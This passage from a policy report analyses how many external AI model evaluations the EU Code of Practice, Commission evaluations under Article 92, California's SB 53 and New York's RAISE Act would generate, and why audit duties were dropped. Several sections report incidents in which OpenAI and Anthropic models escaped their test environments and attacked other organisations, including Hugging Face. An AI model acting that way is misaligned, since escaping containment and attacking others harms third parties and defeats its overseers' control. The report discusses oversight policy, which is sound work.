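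The exemption is also weak as a safety rule, because no outsider needs to have tested the reference model. A model from early 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. A newer model whose developer found no evaluator can also serve as one, if the model went through the rest of the assessment. Several models could therefore be exempt because they resemble one that only its developer has tested.

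If a reference model loses its status, for example because a serious incident casts doubt on its safety, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the evaluations it had been exempt from. If two smaller models had relied on that reference model for all four risks and the signatory found no replacement, it would have to complete eight external evaluations in that time (calculated).

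### The exemption when no evaluator can be found

A signatory can also do without external evaluators if it fails to appoint a qualified one despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an early search. The 20 business days for testing are separate, so a developer that ran the call and then the tests would need 40 business days, or about eight weeks, plus time for contracts (calculated).

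A shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a signatory from external evaluation. The signatory doesn't have to delay the release, offer more money, or search again once an evaluator becomes available. The phrase "fail to appoint" could also cover cases where an evaluator has free staff but turns down the contract because the signatory offers too little access. The exemption could prolong the shortage, since evaluators have less reason to hire when signatories can lawfully release models without them.

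A signatory that uses no external evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. It may therefore need stronger safeguards or a narrower release, although it decides how much the missing evaluation matters. It must also justify the omission in its Model Report. Small and mid-sized signatories can ask the AI Office for support, which makes it harder for them to claim that no help was available.

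Much depends on what the AI Office accepts as an early search. The Code's recitals say it should be interpreted in light of its purpose, so a call for evaluators published a few weeks before a fixed launch date shouldn't be enough. Large developers have little excuse for starting late, since they may have to notify the Commission of a model before they start training it. The AI Office could reasonably ask which evaluators they approached, when, and on what terms.

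### Security reviews and access after release

The Code provides for two other kinds of outside work, which should not be counted as model evaluations. One is the independent security review under Appendix 4.5. Signatories commission regular reviews, as appropriate, if they lack the expertise to check whether their own defences work. A company with a strong security team could argue that it needs none. A model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download is also exempt from the whole security commitment.

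The Code sets no frequency for these reviews. If 5 to 15 providers each commissioned one a year, there would be 5 to 15 reviews a year (calculated). Security firms could do much of this work, so it would not have to take staff away from the organisations that test for biological or manipulation risks.

The other kind is testing after release. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are also exempt.

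This could be a large improvement on the ordinary customer access that most evaluators had in 2025, but the developer only has to provide access. It doesn't have to commission or pay for a study, and no evaluator has to apply. The measure could produce dozens of studies a year or hardly any, depending on who funds the evaluators and how developers interpret "adequate". Any estimate would be a guess, so the yearly figures below leave these studies out.

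Signatories and the AI Office were still discussing how to monitor released models a year after the Code came out. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the 17 July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, the body in which they meet. The AI Office explained at the meeting how analysing the way people use a model can support monitoring and supplement pre-release tests. Developers hold that usage data themselves, so this form of monitoring may create no work for external evaluators.

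### Yearly demand under the Code

With one organisation per risk and no exemptions, the three inputs from the previous section give these totals.

| Case | New models or releases a year | External evaluations a year (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Central | 15 | 15 × 4 = 60 |
| High | 60 | 60 × 4 = 240 |

The low case fits the signatory list well, since it amounts to one new model from each of the five signatories on Epoch AI's list. In the variant where the Commission applies the 10^25 threshold with few exceptions, about 30 models would require 120 evaluations (calculated).

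The high case now looks less likely. It assumes that all 60 releases would need fresh outside testing for all four risks, although many new versions would qualify as similarly safe or could rely on earlier tests. One argument for it has also weakened. Huxiu reported that more than 30 companies had received requests for information from the AI Office, which suggested that there might be many providers with systemic-risk models. But according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, those companies received a separate set of questions about copyright and training data. They had not published the summaries of training content required for all general-purpose models, regardless of how powerful the models are.

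The central figure depends on how often signatories can use the similarly-safe exemption and on how much outside testing they repeat when they update a Model Report. The next table assumes one six-monthly update during the year for each non-exempt model and counts none for exempt models.

| Share of model-and-risk pairs exempt as similarly safe | Updates reuse all earlier external tests | Updates repeat a quarter of them | Updates repeat all of them |
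|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 75 | 120 |
| One quarter | 45 | 56 | 90 |
| One half | 30 | 38 | 60 |

The figures in the table are calculated from assumed shares. In the middle cell, for example, 60 evaluations fall to 45 after exemptions, and repeating a quarter of those adds about 11. The corners of the table seem unlikely. Half of the pairs would be exempt only if about half of the new models near the frontier were no better than something their developers had already assessed. Repeating every test would mean that each update made all the earlier outside work obsolete. A range of 45 to 75, with a midpoint of 60, is more plausible. As in the counting formula, these figures include evaluations that developers skip because they can't find an evaluator.

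Accounting for developers that haven't signed the Code may require a larger correction. The central estimate of 60 is calculated as if the providers of all 15 models followed it. If signatories made about 70% of the models, as on Epoch AI's list, they would have committed to about 42 evaluations, and the table's full range of 30 to 120 would become about 21 to 84 (calculated). That share could be too low for future years, since Amazon and Microsoft have signed and may train larger models than those on the list. Non-signatories may also hire evaluators to help convince the Commission. The estimate of 60 is best understood as demand if the Code became normal practice for every developer near the frontier, and 42 as a rough figure for demand from signatories alone.

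### Evidence of compliance in 2026

These totals describe what signatories should obtain, but much less is public about what they do obtain. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported at the end of July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code. A company's account of its own practices is weak evidence of compliance with Appendix 3.5. Showing compliance would require a record of who tested which model for each of the four risks, or why nobody did.

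Signatories must put most of that record in their Model Reports. Under Measures 7.3 and 7.4, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a Model Report must describe the access and resources that external evaluators received, explain why the developer chose them, and include any reports the evaluators wrote, as far as confidentiality allows. If no external evaluator took part, the Model Report must justify the exemption. Model Reports go to the AI Office, and signatories publish only a summary, and only so far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must outline the results of the risk assessment, but it need not name the evaluators or mention that a public call failed to find any.

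A count based on system cards would therefore give only a minimum number of external evaluations. A card that describes an outside cyber test shows that one of the four evaluations took place. If it doesn't mention an outside manipulation test, the reason could be an exemption, a confidential test or a breach of the Code, so the count couldn't establish how many evaluations were missing.

The AI Office is better placed to find out. On 29 August 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information under the Act, and according to Mondaq, the safety questions cover independent external model evaluations, among other subjects. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The requests are legally binding, and a developer that gives incorrect,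 incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. Signatories may not be penalised for early gaps in compliance, because the Commission has promised not to treat them as having broken the Code merely because they didn't implement all of it immediately after signing.

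## Evaluations ordered by the European Commission

The European Commission can also test a model itself, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. *Article 92* of the AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for doing so. It may check whether a developer complies with the Act if its formal requests for information haven't provided enough evidence to decide. It may also investigate the EU-wide risks of a systemic-risk model. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

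An investigation of risks may follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* (2026) describes the panel as 60 independent experts supporting the AI Office. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The AI Office doesn't have to evaluate the model after an alert, and it can also evaluate models without one.

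### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

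*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure for these evaluations. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers were doing.

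This is much more than the Commission could get before August. In May 2026 it depended on what developers offered, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. The regulation lets it find them by publishing a call for expressions of interest, keeping a standing list of those who qualify and picking from it without a further procedure, appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or buying the work through public procurement. A standing list or a panel appointment would be much quicker than a new tender, which would matter if the Commission needed results before a model's release.

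### Enforcement since August 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. The best evidence that it had not ordered one is a spokesperson's statement in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The statement concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Commission could have ordered an unannounced evaluation of another developer's model. This seems unlikely, because those two companies have received the most scrutiny.

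Before the powers took effect, a Commission official said the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The binding requests of late August fit that approach, since they ask for documents and explanations and don't require access to a model. Virkkunen told reporters that the safety questions went to all the main AI companies and that all had replied by 9 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

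In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says the AI Act requires external experts to test very capable models. That goes further than the Act's text, and she may have been describing the Act and the Code together. If the AI Office enforced her reading, developers that haven't signed the Code would need outside evaluators too. The central estimate of demand would then rise from about 42 external evaluations a year, for signatories alone, towards 60.

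The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. Bloomberg dates these questions to October, while Virkkunen gave 6 November. There may have been two rounds, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* mentions two requests to each company and replies on 24 November. The scientific panel had met on 9 October, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office sent requests on the panel's advice, but doesn't mention a qualified alert.

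Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Proceedings can lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but they do not require an evaluation, since the Commission could complete them using documents alone. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission evaluate a model without first opening proceedings.

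The incidents happened during testing, so they may fall under the Act's exemption for research before release. Experts cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* think the Act doesn't apply to the incidents, but a Commission official argues that it can apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission may have trouble demanding access to an unreleased model, and its evaluations would mostly come after release.

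### The AI Office's contracts and staff

The AI Office has already hired outside help with model testing. Its tender for technical assistance was worth 9.08 million euros, divided into six lots, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter. The winners of some lots have announced their awards.

| Lot | Subject | Contractors identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
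| 2 | Cyber offence | None |
| 3 | Loss of control | None |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not identified |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group and collaborators |
| 6 | Software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents | None |

The first four lots match the four risks the Code singles out. The details of Lot 1 come from FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), which says the work will last three years. A FAR.AI newsletter, *From Discovery to Deployment*, mentions only "the next year", perhaps because it describes the first phase. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the Code, announced that it would develop risk models and evaluations for sociotechnical risks.

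Only part of the money is for testing models. Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the contractors on the five risk lots also hold workshops, work out how harm could occur, build evaluation tools that only the Commission can use, adapt public tests, and brief the AI Office on new developments. They provide "ad hoc and on demand services for complex evaluations" as well. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help.

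The notice links this work to Article 92 and to routine monitoring under Article 89. A contractor could therefore test a publicly available model through an ordinary customer account without a formal evaluation. FAR.AI's contract includes assessments of frontier models, so some testing for the Commission may already be under way.

The AI Office also needs its own staff to choose models, negotiate access and interpret the results. In July 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter endorsed a safety unit of 100 people. It is unclear how close the unit has come to that number. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise.

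### How many evaluations these resources allow

If all six contracts last three years, the tender provides about 3 million euros a year. At an assumed 1,000 euros per person-day, that would pay for about 3,000 person-days, or 14 person-years (both calculated). The next table varies the team size and the share of that time used for on-demand evaluations, and assumes that each team works for the 20 business days the Code suggests.

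| Case | Share of time for evaluations | Person-days available | Person-days per evaluation | Evaluations a year (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 300 | 160 (eight people) | 2 |
| Central | 25% | 750 | 80 (four people) | 9 |
| High | 50% | 1,500 | 40 (two people) | 38 |

The central figure of 9 evaluations would be enough to cover about two models for all four of the Code's risks. That figure could easily be too high, because one large uplift study with human participants might use up much of a year's budget. The contracts also divide the money by subject, so the AI Office may not be able to spend unused money for manipulation on a cyber test.

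The AI Office's own staff could add to this. If ten of them spent a fifth of their time on testing, they would provide 440 person-days a year, enough for five or six evaluations of the central size. A safety unit of 100 working this way could do 55 (both calculated). That seems optimistic, since the same people would have to read Model Reports, assess replies to information requests and prepare any proceedings. Using its own staff wouldn't take up outside organisations' time, although the AI Office may have to recruit from them.

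None of these figures depends on how many models developers release. If the number of new models near the frontier rose from 15 to 30 a year, full demand under the Code would rise from 60 evaluations to 120. The Commission's contracts would still pay for about 9, so its coverage of the model-and-risk pairs would fall from 15% to 7.5% (calculated). To keep coverage at 15%, the Commission would need twice the budget or evaluations that took half as much work.

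Funding limits how many evaluations the AI Office can carry out, but Article 92 sets no minimum, so the Office could have the capacity for 9 and carry out none. There is political pressure both for and against evaluations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil-society groups urge the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups argue that the strictest duties now rely on what developers say about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those claims. However, Bloomberg notes that formal probes could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

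A reasonable estimate is 0 to 10 evaluations a year while the present contracts last. The lower end is more likely until the Commission has used the power once and learned how quickly developers provide access. A serious incident on the EU market could raise the number to the top of the range within months, because the AI Office might want to test several companies' models for the same risk.

### Shared evaluators and conflicts of interest

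The Commission needs people who understand a specific danger, can bring out a model's full capabilities, and can protect secrets. Developers that follow the Code need the same people. Some fields may have few such people, and governments already rely on the same ones. SecureBio (2026), which develops tests for biological threats, describes its part in Lot 1 as its second major government contract of this kind, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

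Experts appointed under Article 92 must meet the conditions in Article 68, which include independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Read strictly, this could exclude most organisations whose business is testing models, since developers are among their main potential customers. The implementing regulation is more flexible. It requires the Commission to consider several factors, none of which automatically disqualifies an expert: any contracts with the developer concerned, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months; shared ownership, management, staff or resources; and earlier appointments by the Commission.

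Suppose a developer hires a biology team in March to test a new model before release, and the Commission wants the same team to evaluate that model in October. The contract falls within the 12 months, and the team would in effect be checking its own work, so the Commission should probably choose someone else. If the team had worked only for a rival developer, the contract would still count, but the case for excluding the team would be weaker. Developers can also raise concerns about an expert's independence, and one might well object to a team that a competitor had just paid.

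The Commission therefore has to choose between independence and capacity when it selects evaluators. If it accepts evaluators that have recently worked for other developers, it can use experienced teams but will compete with developers for their time. If it rejects them, evaluators may have to choose between working for the Commission and working for developers, and each team that chose the Commission would leave developers with one fewer to hire under the Code.

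The rules cover interests unrelated to developers in less detail. SaferAI, one of the Lot 1 contractors, was also behind a letter before August that urged the Commission to use its new powers. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to "set the tone for years". An organisation with that view can still test a model fairly, but a developer facing an unfavourable result could point out that its evaluator had campaigned for enforcement and was being paid to support it.

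## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to using outside evaluators. California and New York only require developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, so any demand these laws create for evaluations depends on what developers promise in their published frameworks.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers outside assessment in two places.

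The law requires a developer's safety framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The fifth is "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of safeguards against them. The law sets no minimum number of evaluators and no standard for their qualifications, access or working time. A developer could comply by writing that it tests its models itself and brings in outsiders when it sees a need.

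The other is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". That extent can be zero, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the clause this way in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), adding "(if any)" after the mention of evaluators. Frontier developers below the revenue limit publish a shorter report with no entry on evaluators.

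Even when evaluators took part, the developer doesn't have to name them in its report, state how long they worked or reproduce their findings. It may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Developers also have some control over how many reports they publish, because the framework explains how they decide when a modified model needs a new one. Suppose a company releases two new models and six updates in a year. It publishes eight reports if it treats every update as a substantial modification, and two if it treats none that way.

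SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Five companies reporting quarterly would send 20 summaries a year. Their own staff could write all 20, since this provision doesn't mention outside evaluators.

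These summaries are confidential, so if an outside team did examine an internal model, the public might never learn of it. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill's late changes shows that an earlier version would have made the internal-use assessments public. The change matters because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were in internal testing.

### What New York adds

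The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), replaced the whole article, so commentaries written before then can mislead. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes a law that applies to "large developers", a category that the final text changed to large frontier developers, defined partly by revenue.

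New York's final text follows California's closely on outside evaluators. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" third-party assessment, which is slightly stricter than California's requirement to describe how it approaches the subject. New York's wording might rule out a one-sentence answer, but a detailed account of how a company tests its models without outsiders would still satisfy "in detail". The clause on transparency reports has the same wording as California's.

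Other parts of the law differ more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, calls some of them "a marked departure".

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty to hire an outside evaluator or auditor | None | None |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the developer specifies | Quarterly, or as the developer and the state office agree |
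| Deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years, or sooner if ownership or other details change |
| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars for a first violation, 3 million for each later one |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | None of this breadth | Yes |

To register, a company files a disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, but nothing about testing. Without a current statement, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and it risks a penalty of 1,000 dollars a day. Large frontier developers must also pay a share of the costs of DIGIT, the state office that administers the law. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September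 that registration would begin in November. The online portal has since opened, and companies have until 1 January to register, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the register should help settle how many companies these laws cover. Current counts differ. CSIS used only models with published computation estimates as of May 2026 and found only OpenAI and xAI above the limits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. The earlier estimate of about five companies, or perhaps ten, falls between these partial counts and the larger number of developers with enough revenue.

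DIGIT can also write regulations, including new requirements to report or publish safety information. It probably couldn't use this power to require developers to hire evaluators, since the text refers only to information, but it could specify what developers must disclose when they use evaluators.

New York is also building its own evaluator. The Paypers describes a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The RAISE Act doesn't give the state the European Commission's power to demand access to a model, so the centre will have to rely on ordinary customer access unless developers agree to more. No law sets how many models it must test.

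### How both bills lost their audit duties

Both bills once required an annual audit by an outside organisation. California's legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it in September. Under the July version, an auditor would have checked whether a large developer complied with its own safety protocol. The requirement would have begun only in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" needed time to grow. The committee therefore treated a possible shortage of auditors as a reason to delay the requirement rather than drop it.

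The committee presented the audits as a way to carry out the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024. According to CSIS, the group's report proposed that independent experts test models' performance, safety and vulnerabilities. An annual check on whether a company follows its own protocol is narrower, because the auditor could find that the company had run every test it promised even if the tests were poor.

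*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, discusses a version of the bill that no longer had the audit duty. Late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The enacted text has a long list of findings on the value of transparency, but doesn't explain why the legislature removed the audit duty.

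According to CSIS, the original version of New York's bill also required third-party audits, but the requirement met "fierce opposition" and is missing from the signed text. The bill lost its whistleblower protections as well. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that Assembly member Alex Bores, a sponsor, argued that existing labour law already covered most of the conduct in question. His argument doesn't explain why the audit requirement was dropped, because labour law doesn't require anyone to audit an AI company.

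An earlier Assembly version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". An evaluator with those records could have repeated a developer's test without designing a new one. The final law has no such requirement.

The industry's recorded objections are to the bills in general. The Kiowa County Press quotes an opponent of SB 53 who called it "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and complained that it wasn't tied to measurable standards. The second complaint is relevant to audits because an auditor needs something definite to check, but a company can partly solve this problem by writing a precise protocol. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Hochul to veto the New York bill in June 2025.

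The abandoned clauses would have required each covered company to undergo one audit a year under each state's law. If five to ten companies were covered, that would have meant 10 to 20 audits a year with separate audits for each state, or 5 to 10 if one audit could satisfy both (all totals calculated).

Those totals would have applied only from 2030, when California's duty was due to start. If New York's had started with the rest of the RAISE Act in January 2027, it would have required 15 to 30 audits over the three years before California's first (calculated). New York could also have covered a different number of companies, since an earlier version of the bill used developers' training costs instead of their revenue as the threshold. By 2030, more companies will probably have trained models above 10^26 FLOP. If the number doubles by then, California alone would have needed 10 to 20 audits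 a year (calculated).

CSIS discusses these clauses as third-party evaluations, but California's was clearly an audit duty as this report uses the term. If it had survived, California would still require no external evaluations. The audits could have raised demand for them indirectly, because a developer that expected an auditor to check its promises would have had a stronger reason to keep them. Of the three states, only Illinois went on to enact an annual audit requirement.

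### When a promise becomes binding

Both laws hold large developers to their published frameworks, so a voluntary promise of outside testing in a framework is enforceable. If a company promises an outside biology test before every major release and then skips one, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

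The maximum penalty of one million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company above the 500 million dollar limit (calculated), but it would cover the cost of roughly a dozen evaluations. This uses the figures assumed earlier for the European Commission's evaluations, 80 person-days at 1,000 euros each, or 80,000 euros per evaluation. A developer would therefore save little money by breaking its promise, and might do so mainly to avoid delaying a release.

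Neither law explains how to count violations when a developer skips several tests. A court could treat the whole failure as one violation or each skipped test as a separate one. If a developer skipped three tests and a court counted them separately, the maximum penalty would be 3 million dollars in California. In New York it could be 7 million dollars, with 1 million for the first violation and 3 million for each of the other two. Both totals are calculated from the maximum penalties per violation.

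A company whose framework commits it to outside tests risks penalties if it skips them. It can avoid that risk by leaving the decision to itself, so lawyers will prefer phrases such as "where appropriate". The laws may therefore discourage the firm promises on which committed demand depends, since even a company that already tests thoroughly has little legal reason to promise that it always will.

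A developer can also withdraw a promise. It has 30 days to publish the change, and the statutory text doesn't settle whether the old promise still binds it until then. Suppose a developer drops its promise of outside testing on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. It could argue that it met the deadline and complied with the framework in force on the release date. An attorney general could reply that the published version was still binding on 10 March. The attorney general's reading fits the purpose of a published framework better.

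Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that tells customers that independent experts test all its models could break this rule if the experts had tested only one. Because the rule covers claims about past and present practice, it can expose a false account of testing, but it doesn't require the company to test more.

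A promise of security audits in a framework would be just as binding as a promise of external model evaluations, but it would not add to the number of evaluations.

A developer's promise to use third parties may also create no work for private evaluators. If its framework promises outside testing without saying who will do it, the developer could fulfil that promise with tests run by government staff, which would still count as external evaluations. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test their models before release.

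### Yearly demand under both laws

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires external evaluations or external audits, so required demand under both laws is zero, however many models or companies they cover.

Committed demand depends on the wording of the frameworks. The next table applies three possible promises to three yearly numbers of new models: 5 (one from each of five companies), 15 (the central estimate for models near the frontier) and 23 (the median forecast of new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027). The third promise covers three types of risk, because the state laws leave out harmful manipulation.

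| Promise in every developer's framework | 5 models | 15 models | 23 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing when the developer thinks it appropriate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One outside test for each new model | 5 | 15 | 23 |
| One outside test for each of three risks | 15 | 45 | 69 |

All the figures are calculated from these assumed promises, not from the five companies' current frameworks. A count based on the frameworks would give one number for each developer. The total would probably fall between the totals in the rows, since one company might promise a test for every risk and another might promise nothing definite.

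A reasonable range is 0 to 45 external evaluations a year, with 15 as a working figure. There would be 15 if companies promised one test for each model near the frontier, or if five companies each promised three tests of one new model. The low end is a serious possibility because the safest choice for a company is wording that leaves external testing to its discretion. The total would reach 69 only if every developer above the US threshold promised full coverage, including those whose models are well behind the leaders by 2027.

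If developers also promised to repeat the outside test after every substantial update, and all 15 models received one such update during the year, the working figure would double to 30 (calculated). But most of these evaluations wouldn't add to European demand, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have already committed to outside testing under the Code.

Federal law could remove even this demand. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 had set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to CSIS. If a federal law replaced the two states' rules without a similar duty to comply with published frameworks, developers could again choose whether to keep their promises.

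### Whether disclosure is enough

Developers can comply with SB 53 and the RAISE Act by truthfully summarising what they did, however little outside evaluation that involved. One developer could hire three specialist teams for a month each and give them a version of its model without safeguards, another could let one consultant try the public version for two days, and a third could use no outsiders. The Code of Practice would distinguish between them because, unlike the two state laws, it sets conditions for evaluators' expertise and access and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

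This is a serious weakness if outside testing is meant to check the developer's own judgement. CSIS quotes Yoshua Bengio, who led the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, as arguing that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". He and others were defending the Code's requirement against industry objections. The argument applies more strongly to California and New York, where a company may do all the evaluation itself as long as it says so.

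The case for disclosure starts with the finding in SB 53 that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". A developer that reports no outside testing may have to explain itself to journalists, business customers and investors, especially if its rivals report a lot. The developer can respond by arranging tests when good evaluators are available, without having to hire a poor one to meet a legal deadline.

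The limited supply of evaluators gives this argument some support. If the two states had required one outside test for each of three risks, the 23 new models forecast above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 would have needed 69 evaluations (calculated), more than the central estimate of 60 for the EU. Some developers might have had to delay releases while waiting for qualified teams, or turned to less qualified ones. California's legislators had the same concern about auditors when they put off the first audits until 2030.

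But pressure works only if readers can tell good testing from bad, and a summary of the "extent" of outside involvement may not include enough detail for that. If one developer reports "extensive external testing" and another reports "independent red-teaming", a customer can't tell which evaluators had more time or better access. The word "extent" does give the attorneys general a possible basis for action, since describing two days of work as extensive could be misleading. Summaries would be more useful if they gave the evaluator's name, the number of person-days, the level of access, and whether the evaluator could publish its findings.

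New York could require such details without a new law, because DIGIT can add reporting and publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. Developers would still be free to use no evaluators, so the rule wouldn't create a queue for them. But it would give a company that pays for a thorough evaluation some visible advantage over one that pays for a superficial one. California only encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

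California has instead tried to improve the supply of outside assessors. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" from 1 January 2027. These organisations will have to show suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum legal compliance. AI safety groups supported the bill, while technology trade associations opposed it.

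CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire outside evaluators, so the number of required evaluations remains zero. The laws could still make disclosures more informative. If a developer reports that a recognised organisation tested its model, readers will know that the organisation has met the state's conditions, although they may not know how many days it spent testing.

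## Annual audits in Illinois and promises of outside assessors

Illinois enacted the audit requirement that California and New York dropped. From 2028, SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The Senate passed the final bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan, and the governor signed it in July 2026.

### What the auditor checks

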